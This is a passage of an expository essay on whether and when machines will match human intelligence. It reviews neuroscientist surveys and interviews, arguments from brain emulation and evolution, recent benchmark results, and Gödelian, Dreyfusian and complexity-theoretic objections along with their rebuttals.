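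### What respondents thought their colleagues believed

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked respondents to guess how other participants would answer a question about decoding memories from a preserved brain. These guesses had a rank correlation of 0.76 with respondents' own estimates, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rankings match perfectly. This was the strongest relationship between any two answers in the survey.

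Respondents therefore tended to think that their colleagues agreed with them, whether they gave memory decoding a high or a low probability. Yet they were all guessing about the same set of people, whose answers clustered around two very different values. The correlation doesn't show why. People may assume that others think as they do, or may adjust their own views towards what they believe their colleagues think. Either way, a neuroscientist's impression of what most neuroscientists believe is a poor substitute for a survey, and Koch's remark about "most" experts may be no more than an impression.

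Navarro-Peña and colleagues also argue that neuroscientists misjudge one another's views. In their survey, 63.6% of respondents held that mental activity is reducible to the brain, while 74.4% thought this view was frequent or very frequent among neuroscientists. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because 74.4% is the share of respondents who called the view frequent, not their estimate of how many colleagues held it. If nearly two-thirds of neuroscientists hold the view, those respondents were right to call it frequent.

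### Why emulation is only indirect evidence

Emulating people would be enough to match human intelligence, but it might not be necessary. Chess programs, for example, beat every human champion without copying anyone's brain.

The survey's definition of emulation is also stricter than it needs to be for this purpose, because the copy must reproduce the original's memories. A copy of a physicist that could do physics as well as she could but remembered nothing of her childhood would fail the survey's test.

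A neuroscientist who expects human emulation should therefore expect machines to match human intelligence, but one who thinks emulation is impossible might also expect machines to do so. The 40% and 62% are best read as a partial answer, since they leave out every other way of building such a machine. The median date of 2125 also doesn't contradict the 2042 forecast for HLMI from AI researchers, who could consider any method.

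### The interviews

Cashin-Garbutt and Kim (2023) put a more direct question to a much smaller group of neuroscientists. *Will AI ever be as flexible as human intelligence?* gives the answers of 17 people who had given seminars at the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, a neuroscience institute in London. Only one, Teresa Guillamón Vivancos, said a flat "no", and Eleonora Russo said "probably not".

Sorting the other 15 takes judgement. Five said yes fairly plainly, and four gave a qualified yes, such as in principle or in certain fields. Three left the question open, and three talked about something else, such as whether AI would be used well. So nine of the 14 who answered leaned towards yes, and two leaned towards no. One of the nine, Dileep George, worked at AI companies. Seminar speakers at one institute are not a representative sample of neuroscientists, so these interviews are more useful for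 the reasons people gave than for the count.

Stanford Medicine's *Can we get along?* has interviews with four more neuroscientists, but most of their answers are about consciousness. Only Ivan Soltesz, who has built a detailed computer model of the hippocampus (a brain structure important for memory), gave a direct forecast. He said that AI will eventually be able to do everything humans can, and sooner than people think. Lisa Giocomo stressed how quickly people adapt to new situations and how they weigh consequences years or decades away. She expected AI to improve and did not rule out that it could do the same.

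#### The brain is physical

Some neuroscientists see the brain as a physical system and so expect machines to match human intelligence. Xin Jin, who studies how the brain controls actions, thought AI would become as intelligent and flexible as humans, "if not more". He argued that evolution adapted people to particular environments and left them with physical limits, such as the need for rest and oxygen. He thought engineers who understood how the brain learns could build the same intelligence without those limits.

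Russo accepted much of the same reasoning but reached a different conclusion. She said that if the mind is only its physical elements, there is no reason not to implement it in an AI system once we understand how those elements work. But she thought we would never understand the mind completely, a doubt that didn't depend on the brain having anything a machine must lack.

#### Biology may matter

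André Fenton of New York University saw no reason in principle why computers couldn't match human intelligence, but he didn't expect it for a very long time. AI developers deliberately leave out most of the brain's biology, such as changes in gene activity and in the proteins a cell makes. Fenton thinks this "dirty cell biology" affects how the whole system behaves. He said a machine might not need it to drive a car, but it might help someone become a better political leader.

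In March 2023, Michael Long, also at New York University, expected AI models to hit a ceiling until researchers accounted for different types of cells and for how dendrites, the branches on which neurons receive signals, process information. AI systems have since become far more capable without copying those features. There may still be a ceiling, but if so, it is higher than the systems of that time might have suggested. Fenton's and Long's arguments also don't rule out that engineers will add whatever biological features turn out to matter.

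#### Understanding first

Guillamón Vivancos answered "no" because, in her view, people are trying to replicate abilities without knowing how they work. She doubted that this could succeed unless we first "understand everything". Jin also thought that we had to understand the brain first, but he expected neuroscientists to do so.

If building the machine requires complete understanding, the outlook is poor. In the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Will we ever understand the brain?* (2025), most of the 12 neuroscientists doubted that we will ever do so fully. Six of the 12 had also answered the 2023 question about AI, including Mark Walton, Pieter Goltstein and Botond Roska, who all doubted that anyone would fully understand the brain. But Walton had said that AI would probably be at least as flexible as people in certain fields, Goltstein had called human-like flexibility probably possible, and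 Roska had declined to rule it out. They evidently didn't think complete understanding was necessary.

Developers of large language models don't need to understand every ability they produce. They train a system on examples and often find out afterwards what it can do. Guillamón Vivancos's argument would be stronger if she named an ability that training cannot produce and that engineers could build only after understanding the brain. Dileep George expects nearly the reverse order, in which understanding the brain will involve building systems with human flexibility and common sense and then mapping them onto the brain's circuits.

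#### Motivation

Nuria Vendrell-Llopis, at the University of California, Berkeley, thought that AI would become as flexible as human intelligence but that motivation would be harder to achieve. She saw little difference between an AI that still needs someone to tell it what to do and a smarter computer program. Roska similarly said that people always program robots, and he highly doubted that an AI robot could create another of its own design. But the AI researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025 mostly thought that AI could come to design its own successors.

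A machine could match human intelligence without having wishes of its own, as long as it did the work when asked. Walton's version of the worry is stronger. He wondered whether AI could judge when to be flexible and when to persist, and mentioned mathematicians who spend decades on one problem before solving it. Knowing when to give up is part of doing research well, so a machine without this judgement would fall short at an intellectual task.

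#### Energy

Alison Barth of Carnegie Mellon University thought that AI would become as flexible as people, but that energy costs could limit how much anyone could use it. The brain uses very little energy and, unlike computers, can repair itself. Julia Harris, then at the Francis Crick Institute in London, suggested that engineers could learn from the brain's efficiency, perhaps by building an AI model that sleeps. Soltesz expected the energy problem to disappear soon, and said he had a grant to develop computers that run on sugar, as brains do.

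High energy costs could keep a machine from counting as HLMI, but they couldn't keep it from matching human intelligence unless it needed so much energy that nobody could run it.

### Intelligence without consciousness

Some of the best-known AI sceptics among neuroscientists doubt that machines will be conscious, not that they will be intelligent. Koch, the clearest example, expected in 2019 that rapid progress would bring machines with human-level intelligence in the coming decades. He also thought that a faithful simulation of a dead person's brain would speak like that person, have access to their memories and show their cravings and fears, but he argued that it would feel nothing.

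His reason comes from integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi devised and Koch helped develop. According to the theory, a system is conscious to the extent that its physical parts have causal power over one another. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, has a great deal of this power. The chips in a digital computer have very little, whatever program they run, so simulating a brain on them would not make them conscious. Koch compares this to a simulated rainstorm, which doesn't make anything wet. He thinks a machine could be conscious if engineers gave its hardware the same kind of physical organisation as the nervous system.

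According to Nautilus' *What Counts as Consciousness*, Koch also strongly doubts that people can upload their minds. Someone with his views could therefore reject the statement about mental uploading in Navarro-Peña's survey and still expect machines to match human intelligence.

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, doubts machine consciousness for a different reason. He argues that consciousness may depend on the biological functions of living things, possibly including metabolism. On this view, a computer might do all of a person's intellectual work without having any experience, because the work doesn't require being alive.

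In *Will artificial general intelligence one day be conscious?*, Cashin-Garbutt and Kim (2023) interviewed Ilana Witten of Princeton University, who also treated intelligence and consciousness as separate questions. She thought AI would one day be able to discover new fields of mathematics but would not have the kind of consciousness people have. Jin and George expected machines to be both intelligent and conscious.

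Doubt about machine consciousness may not be the majority view among people who study consciousness. Francken, Beerendonk and colleagues surveyed 166 consciousness researchers, many of them neuroscientists, in 2018 and 2019 for *An academic survey on theoretical foundations, common assumptions and the current state*. Most believed that machines could have consciousness. Seth co-wrote the paper.

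## Why most experts expect machines to get there

Polls mostly record dates and probabilities, not reasons. In essays and interviews, people who expect machines to match human intelligence usually argue that the brain is a physical system that already produces intelligence, so a machine could too, or they point to how quickly AI systems have improved.

### The argument from the brain

The argument has three premises, and different people are qualified to judge each:

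1. The brain is a physical system, and it produces human intelligence. (This is a question for neuroscientists.)
2. A computer can calculate what the brain does closely enough to behave as intelligently. (Computer scientists know what computers can calculate, and neuroscientists know more about how close is close enough.)
3. Someone could build a computer with enough memory and speed to do it. (This is a question for computer engineers and, in part, AI researchers.)

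If all three are true, a computer could match human intelligence.

Most neuroscientists in Navarro-Peña and colleagues' poll accepted something like the first premise. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argues that every organ of the body, including the brain, appears to be a machine, in the sense that its parts interact according to laws. He doesn't assume that everything about the mind is physical, and he has some sympathy with the view that consciousness is not. But he sees little evidence that anything non-physical influences the brain in a way no machine could copy.

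The usual case for the second premise begins with a result that Turing explained in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). A digital computer can imitate any "discrete-state machine", a machine that jumps from one definite state to another. A table can list what such a machine will do next for each state and input. A computer with enough storage and speed can follow any such table, so the same computer can imitate any number of different machines.

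The brain is not a discrete-state machine, and Turing conceded that a small error in estimating the size of one nerve impulse could make a large difference to what happens next. But he gave the example of a differential analyser, a machine that calculated with continuously varying quantities. A digital computer could not predict the analyser's exact value for pi, but it could choose at random between 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with the middle value the most likely, and a questioner would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart. Similarly, a computer doesn't have to predict what a particular mathematician will say next in order to do mathematics as well as she does.

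*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) gives a similar answer to the objection that brains are chaotic. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so a copy of a brain would soon drift from the original. But real brains are full of random noise and work anyway. If the copy's errors were smaller than that noise, the copy would behave in a way the original might have.

Memory is a smaller obstacle than it was in 1950. Turing reported estimates of the brain's storage capacity from 10<sup>10</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> binary digits. The upper figure is 125 terabytes, which a handful of modern hard drives can hold. A detailed simulation of the brain's cells could need far more memory, as well as enormous processing power.

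Turing admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" and spent much of the paper answering objections. His result about imitation makes it difficult to say that a computer is the wrong kind of thing to be intelligent, unless the brain does something no computer can calculate even approximately, as a few physicists and philosophers believe. The result doesn't show how to write the program.

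### Chalmers's arguments from emulation and evolution

Chalmers goes further than Turing and argues that human-level AI will exist, not just that it could. By AI he means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and for this argument he measures intelligence entirely by behaviour. His emulation argument runs:

1. The human brain is a machine. (Neuroscience)
2. Before long, people will have the capacity to emulate it. (Neuroscience and computing)
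3. If they emulate it, there will be AI. (This is close to a definition, since an emulation behaves roughly as the brain does.)
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

"Before long" means within centuries. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. His examples are disasters, disinclination and active prevention.

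Most of the doubt is about whether people will be able to emulate a brain. Chalmers argues that they will, because computers can simulate microscopic physical processes as closely as anyone likes and he sees no limit to progress in simulating biological machines. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed neuroscientists, who were less sure. The higher of their two median estimates was only 62%, but that was for a copy that kept the original's memories, which Chalmers's argument doesn't require.

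Chalmers also answers people who think the brain relies on processes that no ordinary computer can carry out. He says that engineers could build a machine that used those processes too. This protects his conclusion but makes it less useful here, because the everyday claim is about computers. A machine that exploited some unknown quantum effect, as a brain might, would not be a computer in the usual sense.

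His other argument starts from evolution:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, by mechanical means and without miracles. (Evolutionary biology)
2. If evolution did this, people can produce AI before long. (AI research)
3. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so Chalmers thinks that people, who have foresight, should in principle be able to produce intelligence much faster. Turing had made a similar comparison when he suggested building a program like a child's mind and then educating it. An experimenter would try one "child machine" after another and keep the better ones, much as natural selection does. But an experimenter who found the cause of a weakness could make a change likely to fix it, while evolution depends on chance mutations.

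The evolutionary argument is good evidence that intelligence can arise without a designer, since one case is enough to show that. It is weaker evidence that people can repeat it within centuries. Even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in a trillion, anyone who wondered about it would live on one of those planets, so we can't infer directly from our own existence how much luck it took. Chalmers himself acknowledges that evolution may have needed enormous luck, or a history too complex for anyone to duplicate.

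Neither argument requires engineers to follow the route it describes. Chalmers also lists machine learning, in which a system acquires abilities through training, and direct programming, which he thinks is unlikely to succeed. He admits that every path to AI had "proved surprisingly difficult" by 2010. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at more than one-half.

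### What emulation assumes

Emulation makes the argument from the brain concrete enough to list what could go wrong. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, quotes Anders Sandberg's own division of its assumptions into philosophical issues and empirical facts:

| Assumption | What it means | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Physicalism | Everything, including the mind, depends on the physical | Philosophical |
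| Functionalism | What matters for a mind is how its parts work together, not what they are made of | Philosophical |
| Non-organicism | Copying the parts and their interactions is enough, without understanding the whole | Philosophical |
| Computability | A computer can calculate all the brain activity that affects behaviour | Empirical |
| Scale separation | Below some level of detail, finer details stop mattering | Empirical |
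| Detectability | Instruments can detect the features that matter | Empirical |
| Scanning tractability | Scanning a whole brain in enough detail is practical | Empirical |
| Simulation tractability | A computer that people could actually build can run the result | Empirical |

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 list adds two more conditions, both of which look empirical. Scientists must understand the smallest parts of the simulation well enough to model them accurately, and simulating the brain and only part of the body must be enough to produce accurate behaviour.

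The philosophical assumptions matter less for intelligence than for consciousness. Sandberg and Bostrom call physicalism convenient but not necessary, and they think the claim that an emulation could do a human job requires no strong assumption about the nature of the mind.

The list also includes scale separation, which means that one can predict a system's large-scale behavior without simulating its small-scale details. A programmer can ignore the continuously varying currents in a computer and think only about ones and zeros, because small changes in current don't alter the result. Turbulent fluids lack this separation, because small movements affect large ones at every level. If brains are like computers in this respect, an emulation can leave out most of the chemistry, but Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if brains are like turbulent fluids.

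At a 2007 workshop on brain emulation in Oxford, an informal poll found most support for levels of detail ranging from a model of when each neuron fires and how its connections change to one that also includes the concentrations of chemicals within parts of each cell. Two participants thought that early emulations might need to include proteins as well. André Fenton's point about "dirty cell biology" is partly a disagreement over how much of this detail an emulation needs.

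Non-organicism contradicts Guillamón Vivancos's view that people must understand everything about the brain before they can reproduce it. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish between knowing how a piece of cortex responds to signals and knowing why it is organised that way. An emulation needs mostly the first kind of knowledge, though they think scientists would also need some broader understanding, at least to decide which data to collect and to test whether the copy works.

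### From "possible" to "will happen"

Suppose a computer could match human intelligence. To conclude that one eventually will, a person needs more premises:

1. People will continue the research. (This depends on politics and culture.)
2. The rewards will be large enough to pay for it. (Economics)
3. They will have enough time before something stops them for good. (This depends on war, law, natural disasters and luck.)

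The economic premise is the easiest to defend. A machine that did every job more cheaply than a person would be worth a great deal to its owner, and Sandberg and Bostrom say the economic impact of copyable brains "could be immense". The incentive to build such machines would be weaker if they cost more to run than people, although somebody might still build one for scientific reasons.

More time makes success more likely only if the work can continue. If researchers had a 2% chance of success each year, their chance of having succeeded would be about 87% after a century and about 98% after two. If there were also a 1% chance each year that something ended the work permanently, their chance of ever succeeding would fall to two in three, because success would be only twice as likely as a permanent end in any given year. With an annual risk of 0.1% instead, their chance of ever succeeding would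 be about 95%. These numbers are invented, but they show how two people could agree completely about the technology and still disagree about whether it will ever exist.

A defeater justifies the answer "never" only if it lasts forever. A temporary ban or a war that set technology back by a century would matter much less, since the work could start again.

Experts on brains or algorithms can't tell from their expertise how likely a permanent ban is. Chalmers says that considerations internal to artificial intelligence cannot rule out defeaters. AI researchers may know better than most people how much work remains, how many people are doing it and whether funding is likely to last for the next few years, but they have no special knowledge of 22nd-century politics. ESPAI respondents had to assume that science would continue undisturbed, so anyone who quotes their dates as forecasts of what will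 happen is making that assumption too.

### The argument from progress

AI researchers can also point to progress in their own field. Systems have improved at a growing range of intellectual tasks, including some that critics thought they would never be able to do. Nobody has found a limit that would keep them below human level, so further work will probably close the remaining gaps.

Some recent gains have been very fast. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score was about 5% when the set appeared in July 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. The later score is on a corrected version, which Epoch made after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The corrections explain little of the rise, because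 even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, the early system would have solved only about 9% of the rest.

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out what to do in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, gives a best score of 0.5% for March 2026 in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), also from the foundation, reports that Astra scored 62.7% in September 2026 on the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view, but the 62.7% is the fairer figure to compare with March's.

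*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts that François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, argued in 2019 that most benchmarks measure skill, which developers can produce with enough training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns to do something new instead. A higher score on ARC-AGI-3 is therefore harder to dismiss as memorisation than a higher score on a school exam, though developers can still prepare their systems for that general type of puzzle.

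Neither test involves physical work, which matters for HLMI but not for matching human intelligence.

Reliability over long tasks matters for both. A system that gets each step right 97% of the time will complete twenty steps without a mistake only about 54% of the time, unless it notices and corrects its errors. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) measures how long a task can be, in hours of skilled human work, before a system fails half the time. For an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the figure was at least 16 hours, and METR considers measurements beyond 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. This is far longer than systems could manage a few years ago, but few employers would accept a 50% failure rate on two-day assignments.

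Tests also tend to have clear instructions and answers that someone can mark. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) argues that rising scores don't show that a system has general intelligence, because the available benchmarks don't cover everything it requires. But this objection gives no reason to expect progress to stop before systems gain the abilities they lack.

Turing thought in 1950 that people doubted machines because every machine they had seen was limited, and they assumed those limits were necessary. Recent results are a good answer to that doubt. But someone who has watched scores rise for several years and concludes that they must keep rising is also generalising from the machines she has seen. The argument from progress is strongest when combined with the argument from the brain, which gives a reason to think there is no barrier below human level.

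### The claim that machines are already there

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in the *Nature* essay *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that it does. The four work at the University of California San Diego, in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science. If they are right that a machine has already matched human intelligence, it is too late for a war or ban to prevent it.

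Erika Johnson summarises their case for the university. They define general intelligence as competence across many domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, with strong performance within each. They say it doesn't require perfection, mastery of everything, a body or a human way of thinking, since no individual person knows everything and Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent. They then look for evidence at three levels:

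- ordinary conversation and basic literacy, as in a Turing test
- expert work, such as winning olympiad gold medals and solving PhD-level problems in several fields
- revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few people ever make.

They conclude that the leading language models have reached the first two levels, and that this is as much as we ask of people. As evidence for the conversational level, Johnson cites a March 2025 study in which judges identified GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time.

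Others have made looser versions of the claim. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports that Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, has suggested that some current models are already a kind of AGI, and that she compares the coding ability of the company's model Claude with that of its top engineers. But coding is only one skill, and she has a commercial interest in the answer.

The main objection to Chen and colleagues' argument is that it uses a weak definition of AGI. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus say that AGI originally meant robust competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that benchmark scores can't establish this. They describe an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The two often agreed, but when there was little evidence, people tended to withhold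 judgment while the models remained confident. They also cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, which they find hard to reconcile with general intelligence. Chen and colleagues don't accept economic tests of this kind because they regard profitability as a possible result of intelligence, not part of it.

Chen and colleagues are right that no individual can do everything, but a standard based on one person is lower than the one most of the surveys use. A system could be as versatile as one well-educated person and still be worse than a good surgeon at diagnosis and a good novelist at writing novels. To match people across the full range of intellectual tasks, it would have to be as good as both.

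In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) examined whether several types of definition support a similar claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only definitions based on task performance supported it. Those based on levels of capability, the range of human mental abilities or the efficiency of learning did not, and economic definitions gave no clear answer without evidence that AI was replacing labour. He worked alone and used evidence from 2024 and 2025, before most of the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores, so the result for definitions based on learning might now be closer. The other results depend on abilities that ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure, such as long-term memory.

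A different reply is that behaviour is the wrong evidence altogether. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the claim to functionalism. Alfredo Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argues that because we know language models produce their answers by statistically predicting the next piece of text, we don't need to suppose that they are intelligent. He doesn't think AGI is impossible in principle, but he would require evidence that a system's known mechanism can't fully explain what it does. That requirement is strange if the brain is physical, because neuroscientists may one day explain everything a person does by the mechanisms in her brain, and we wouldn't conclude from this that she had never been intelligent.

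## Why some experts say machines never will

Only a few percent of the researchers polled said that machines will never match people, and the pollsters didn't ask them why. The reasons therefore come from people who have argued the case in print, mostly philosophers, mathematicians and cognitive scientists. Most of them accept that the brain is a physical system, but deny either that a computer could do what the brain does or that anyone could find the right program.

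### Lucas and Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved a result about formal systems, which consist of starting assumptions, called axioms, and fixed rules for deriving theorems from them. A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. For any consistent system that can do simple arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a formula that amounts to "This formula is unprovable in this system". If the system proved the formula, it would have proved a falsehood. So a consistent system can't prove the formula, and the formula is therefore true.

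The philosopher Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued from this that no machine can do everything a mind can:

1. A machine works by definite rules, so the statements it can produce as true match the theorems of some formal system.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, there is a formula (its Gödel sentence) that it cannot produce as true.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the formula is true.
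4. So no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

An engineer could add the missing formula to the machine's axioms, but the enlarged machine would have a new Gödel sentence. Even a machine built to keep adding such sentences would still miss one. If Lucas is right, the majority is wrong to think a computer can calculate what the brain does closely enough to behave as intelligently.

The usual reply, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, is that Gödel's theorem shows only that the formula is true if the system is consistent, and a machine can prove that too. To do better than the machine, a person has to know that its system is consistent, and Lucas gives no good reason to think that people can always know this.

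Raatikainen, in *Remarks on the Gödelian Anti-Mechanist Arguments*, points out that anyone who could always tell whether a system is consistent, as Lucas's argument requires, could also settle a large class of open problems in mathematics. One is Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have been trying to settle it since 1742. Suppose someone adds the conjecture as an axiom to a simple system of arithmetic. If the conjecture is false, some even number is a counterexample, and the system can prove this by checking that number, so it is inconsistent. If the conjecture is true, the system is consistent. Judging whether the system is consistent would therefore settle the conjecture.

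Lucas saw that consistency was a problem. He answered that people's contradictions are mistakes, which they correct when they notice them, whereas an inconsistent system can prove anything. He also thought we must assume we are consistent for thought to be possible. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* notes that having to assume something doesn't make it true. His answer also concerns whether people are consistent, while his argument depends on judging whether any system proposed as a model of them is consistent.

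Gödel's theorem does rule out knowing with mathematical certainty both that one's mind is equivalent to a particular formal system and that the system is consistent. Raatikainen grants this, but few people who think the mind is a machine need to claim that much certainty. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf argued in 1967 that he might be a machine without being able to find out which one. A neuroscientist who worked out her own brain's program by experiment would have good evidence that it was the right program, but no mathematical proof.

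Even a sound version of Lucas's argument would show only that machines have a very small handicap. A machine that failed only to assert its own Gödel sentence could still do research, run a company and teach logic. Turing had already said that catching out one machine in this way was a "petty triumph". Lucas replied that he wanted to know whether minds and machines are the same, not which is superior, and he accepted that machines might outdo people in nearly all respects.

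People may have a similar limitation. In *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), a reply published in the same journal, the philosopher C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so the sentence is true, and everyone except Lucas can say so consistently.

Lucas also allowed that people might one day build a system so complex that it had "a mind of its own". He said it would then no longer be a machine in his sense, even if it were made of valves and relays. So he denied only that a rule-governed computer could match a mind.

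### Penrose's two arguments

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994. He concluded that human mathematicians do not find truths by using a "knowably sound" algorithm, one they could know to prove only true statements. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, accepts this but sees no threat to AI in it, because our reasoning might follow a sound algorithm that we can't recognise as sound. A simulation of a whole brain, for example, would take in a statement and eventually output "yes" or "no", but it would be an enormous process rather than a tidy list of axioms, and nobody could check its soundness by reading through it.

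Penrose had a second argument, which doesn't require anyone to check the algorithm. Penrose (1996) restates it roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that a system F contains every method of proof available to people, or for short, "I am F".
2. I trust those methods, so F must be sound. The larger system made of F plus the assumption "I am F" must then be sound as well.
3. So the Gödel sentence of the larger system is true, and the larger system can't prove it.
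4. But I have just worked out that it is true, using nothing except F and the assumption that I am F.
5. This is a contradiction, so I am not F, and the same reasoning applies to any other system.

Chalmers thinks Penrose wrongly assumes that people can be certain of their own soundness. He constructs a sentence that amounts to "I do not believe this sentence" and imagines a reasoner who always knows what she believes and is certain that her beliefs are consistent. If she believed the sentence, she would also know that she believed it, and her beliefs would conflict. She is certain that they don't conflict, so she concludes that she does not believe the sentence. But that conclusion is the sentence itself, so she believes it after all and has contradicted herself. Her certainty about her own soundness is enough to produce the contradiction, whether or not she is a computer, so Penrose can't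 blame it on the assumption that the mind is computational.

Penrose replied that mathematicians can safely trust themselves about a restricted class of statements, those of the form "this computation never stops", and that his argument needs only these. Chalmers's sentence about belief is not in that class, so the paradox doesn't arise. This is a serious answer, and logicians have continued to analyse Penrose's argument. *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) calls it the most sophisticated and promising argument of its kind, but also reports that most philosophers and logicians don't find such arguments fully convincing.

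Penrose's argument is also difficult to use against human-level AI for a simpler reason. It concerns what mathematicians could establish in principle, and real mathematicians make mistakes. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem, and nobody showed it was wrong until 1890. Penrose answers that such errors are correctable, and he asks how a computation could recognise the ideal standard by which mathematicians correct them. But a machine that made and corrected errors about as well as mathematicians do would match them, even without an ideal standard. GPT-6 Astra's FrontierMath score makes it harder to name a piece of mathematical work that a machine couldn't do without the missing ingredient, though it doesn't refute Penrose's claim about what is possible in principle.

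Penrose also does not believe that natural selection produced an algorithm for advanced set theory, which was of no use to our ancestors. He thinks selection favoured a general ability to understand, which happened to extend to set theory. That is plausible, but a computational ability to learn and reason could also have extended that far by accident.

He also suggests that the brain uses physics that no computer can simulate, possibly in microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells. As Chalmers says, a reader who finds the Gödel arguments unconvincing has little reason to accept this.

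### Dreyfus and the limits of rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus drew on everyday skill to argue, in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), that people act intelligently mainly by seeing what matters in a situation and seldom by following rules. A learner driver may change gear at a speed her instructor has given her. After a few years she changes gear by feel, while talking, and allows for a wet hill without thinking. If asked for her rule, she will probably give one she doesn't follow.

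A programmer who wanted to write this skill down would need facts about roads and engines, plus rules for deciding which facts matter now. Those rules would have exceptions, so she would need more rules for when to apply them, and then rules for applying those. Dreyfus thought the rules would never end. In his view, people avoid this problem because they have bodies, needs and a lifetime of practice, so they can see what is relevant without following rules.

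Dreyfus, too, attacked the premise that a computer can calculate what the brain does closely enough. Turing had already answered a version of this argument in 1950 by distinguishing rules of conduct, such as "stop at red lights", from laws of behaviour, which describe how a body works. A driver may not follow any rules that someone could write down, but her brain cells still obey physical laws, and a computer might use those laws to calculate what her brain does.

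Systems that learn avoid Dreyfus's regress in practice, because it starts only if someone has to state the rules of relevance. Nobody writes those rules for a large language model. Instead, training adjusts billions of numbers until the model responds well to examples. The result is closer to Dreyfus's picture of a skilled person than to the programs he criticised.

In the introduction to *What Computers Still Can't Do*, the 1992 edition of his book, Dreyfus accepted that neural networks avoid the problem of explicit rules, but he doubted that they would generalise as people do. A network can draw many different lessons from the same examples. To draw the ones a person would, he thought, it might need human needs and emotions and a body like ours. This is a reason for pessimism, but it doesn't prove that machines will never match us. Language models have since picked up a great deal of common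 sense from text written by people with bodies and needs, so a system can evidently acquire much of our sense of relevance second-hand. The argument still has some force for skills that people rarely put into words, such as calming a frightened patient. Engineers can test whether recordings, robots or simulated practice can teach these skills.

### The proof that learning is intractable

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claimed to have proved that creating a system with human-like cognition is computationally intractable. A problem is intractable if the computing time needed grows so fast with its size that no realistic computer could finish. A suitable program might still exist under their argument, but nobody could feasibly find it by learning from data. They therefore dispute the expectation that further training will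 close the gaps between machines and people.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many examples as she likes of situations paired with what a person did. Her task is to find a program A, no longer than some fixed limit, such that for a randomly chosen situation s

Pr[A(s) ∈ B<sub>s</sub>] ≥ |B<sub>s</sub>| / |B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours and B<sub>s</sub> the set of human-like ones in situation s, so the fraction is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour by guessing. The term ε(n) is a small margin, which may shrink as the situations get larger, but not too quickly. If one in four possible behaviours would be human-like, guessing succeeds 25% of the time, and the program has to do only slightly better. She doesn't have to succeed every time she tries. The low standard makes the result look very strong, because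 if meeting it is intractable, achieving full human intelligence must be too.

The proof compares her task with a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance, which computer scientists already regarded as intractable. The solver receives samples from some distribution, each a string of zeros and ones with a final bit to predict. Someone guarantees either that a short, fast program predicts the bit perfectly or that no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver must say which. The reasoning is then:

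1. Suppose that Dr Ingenia had an efficient method for her task.
2. Feed the method the samples from the puzzle.
3. If it finds a program that clearly beats chance, the answer is "perfect". If it doesn't, the answer is "chance".
4. The method would therefore solve an intractable puzzle, so no such method exists.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects to the second step. The samples in the puzzle can come from any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. Dr Ingenia's examples come from human behaviour, which is highly structured. People's chess moves, for instance, obey the rules of chess. A method could therefore work well on human behaviour without solving the puzzle. The proof holds only if Dr Ingenia's method has to work on every distribution the puzzle allows, but building a human-like machine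 doesn't require such a method.

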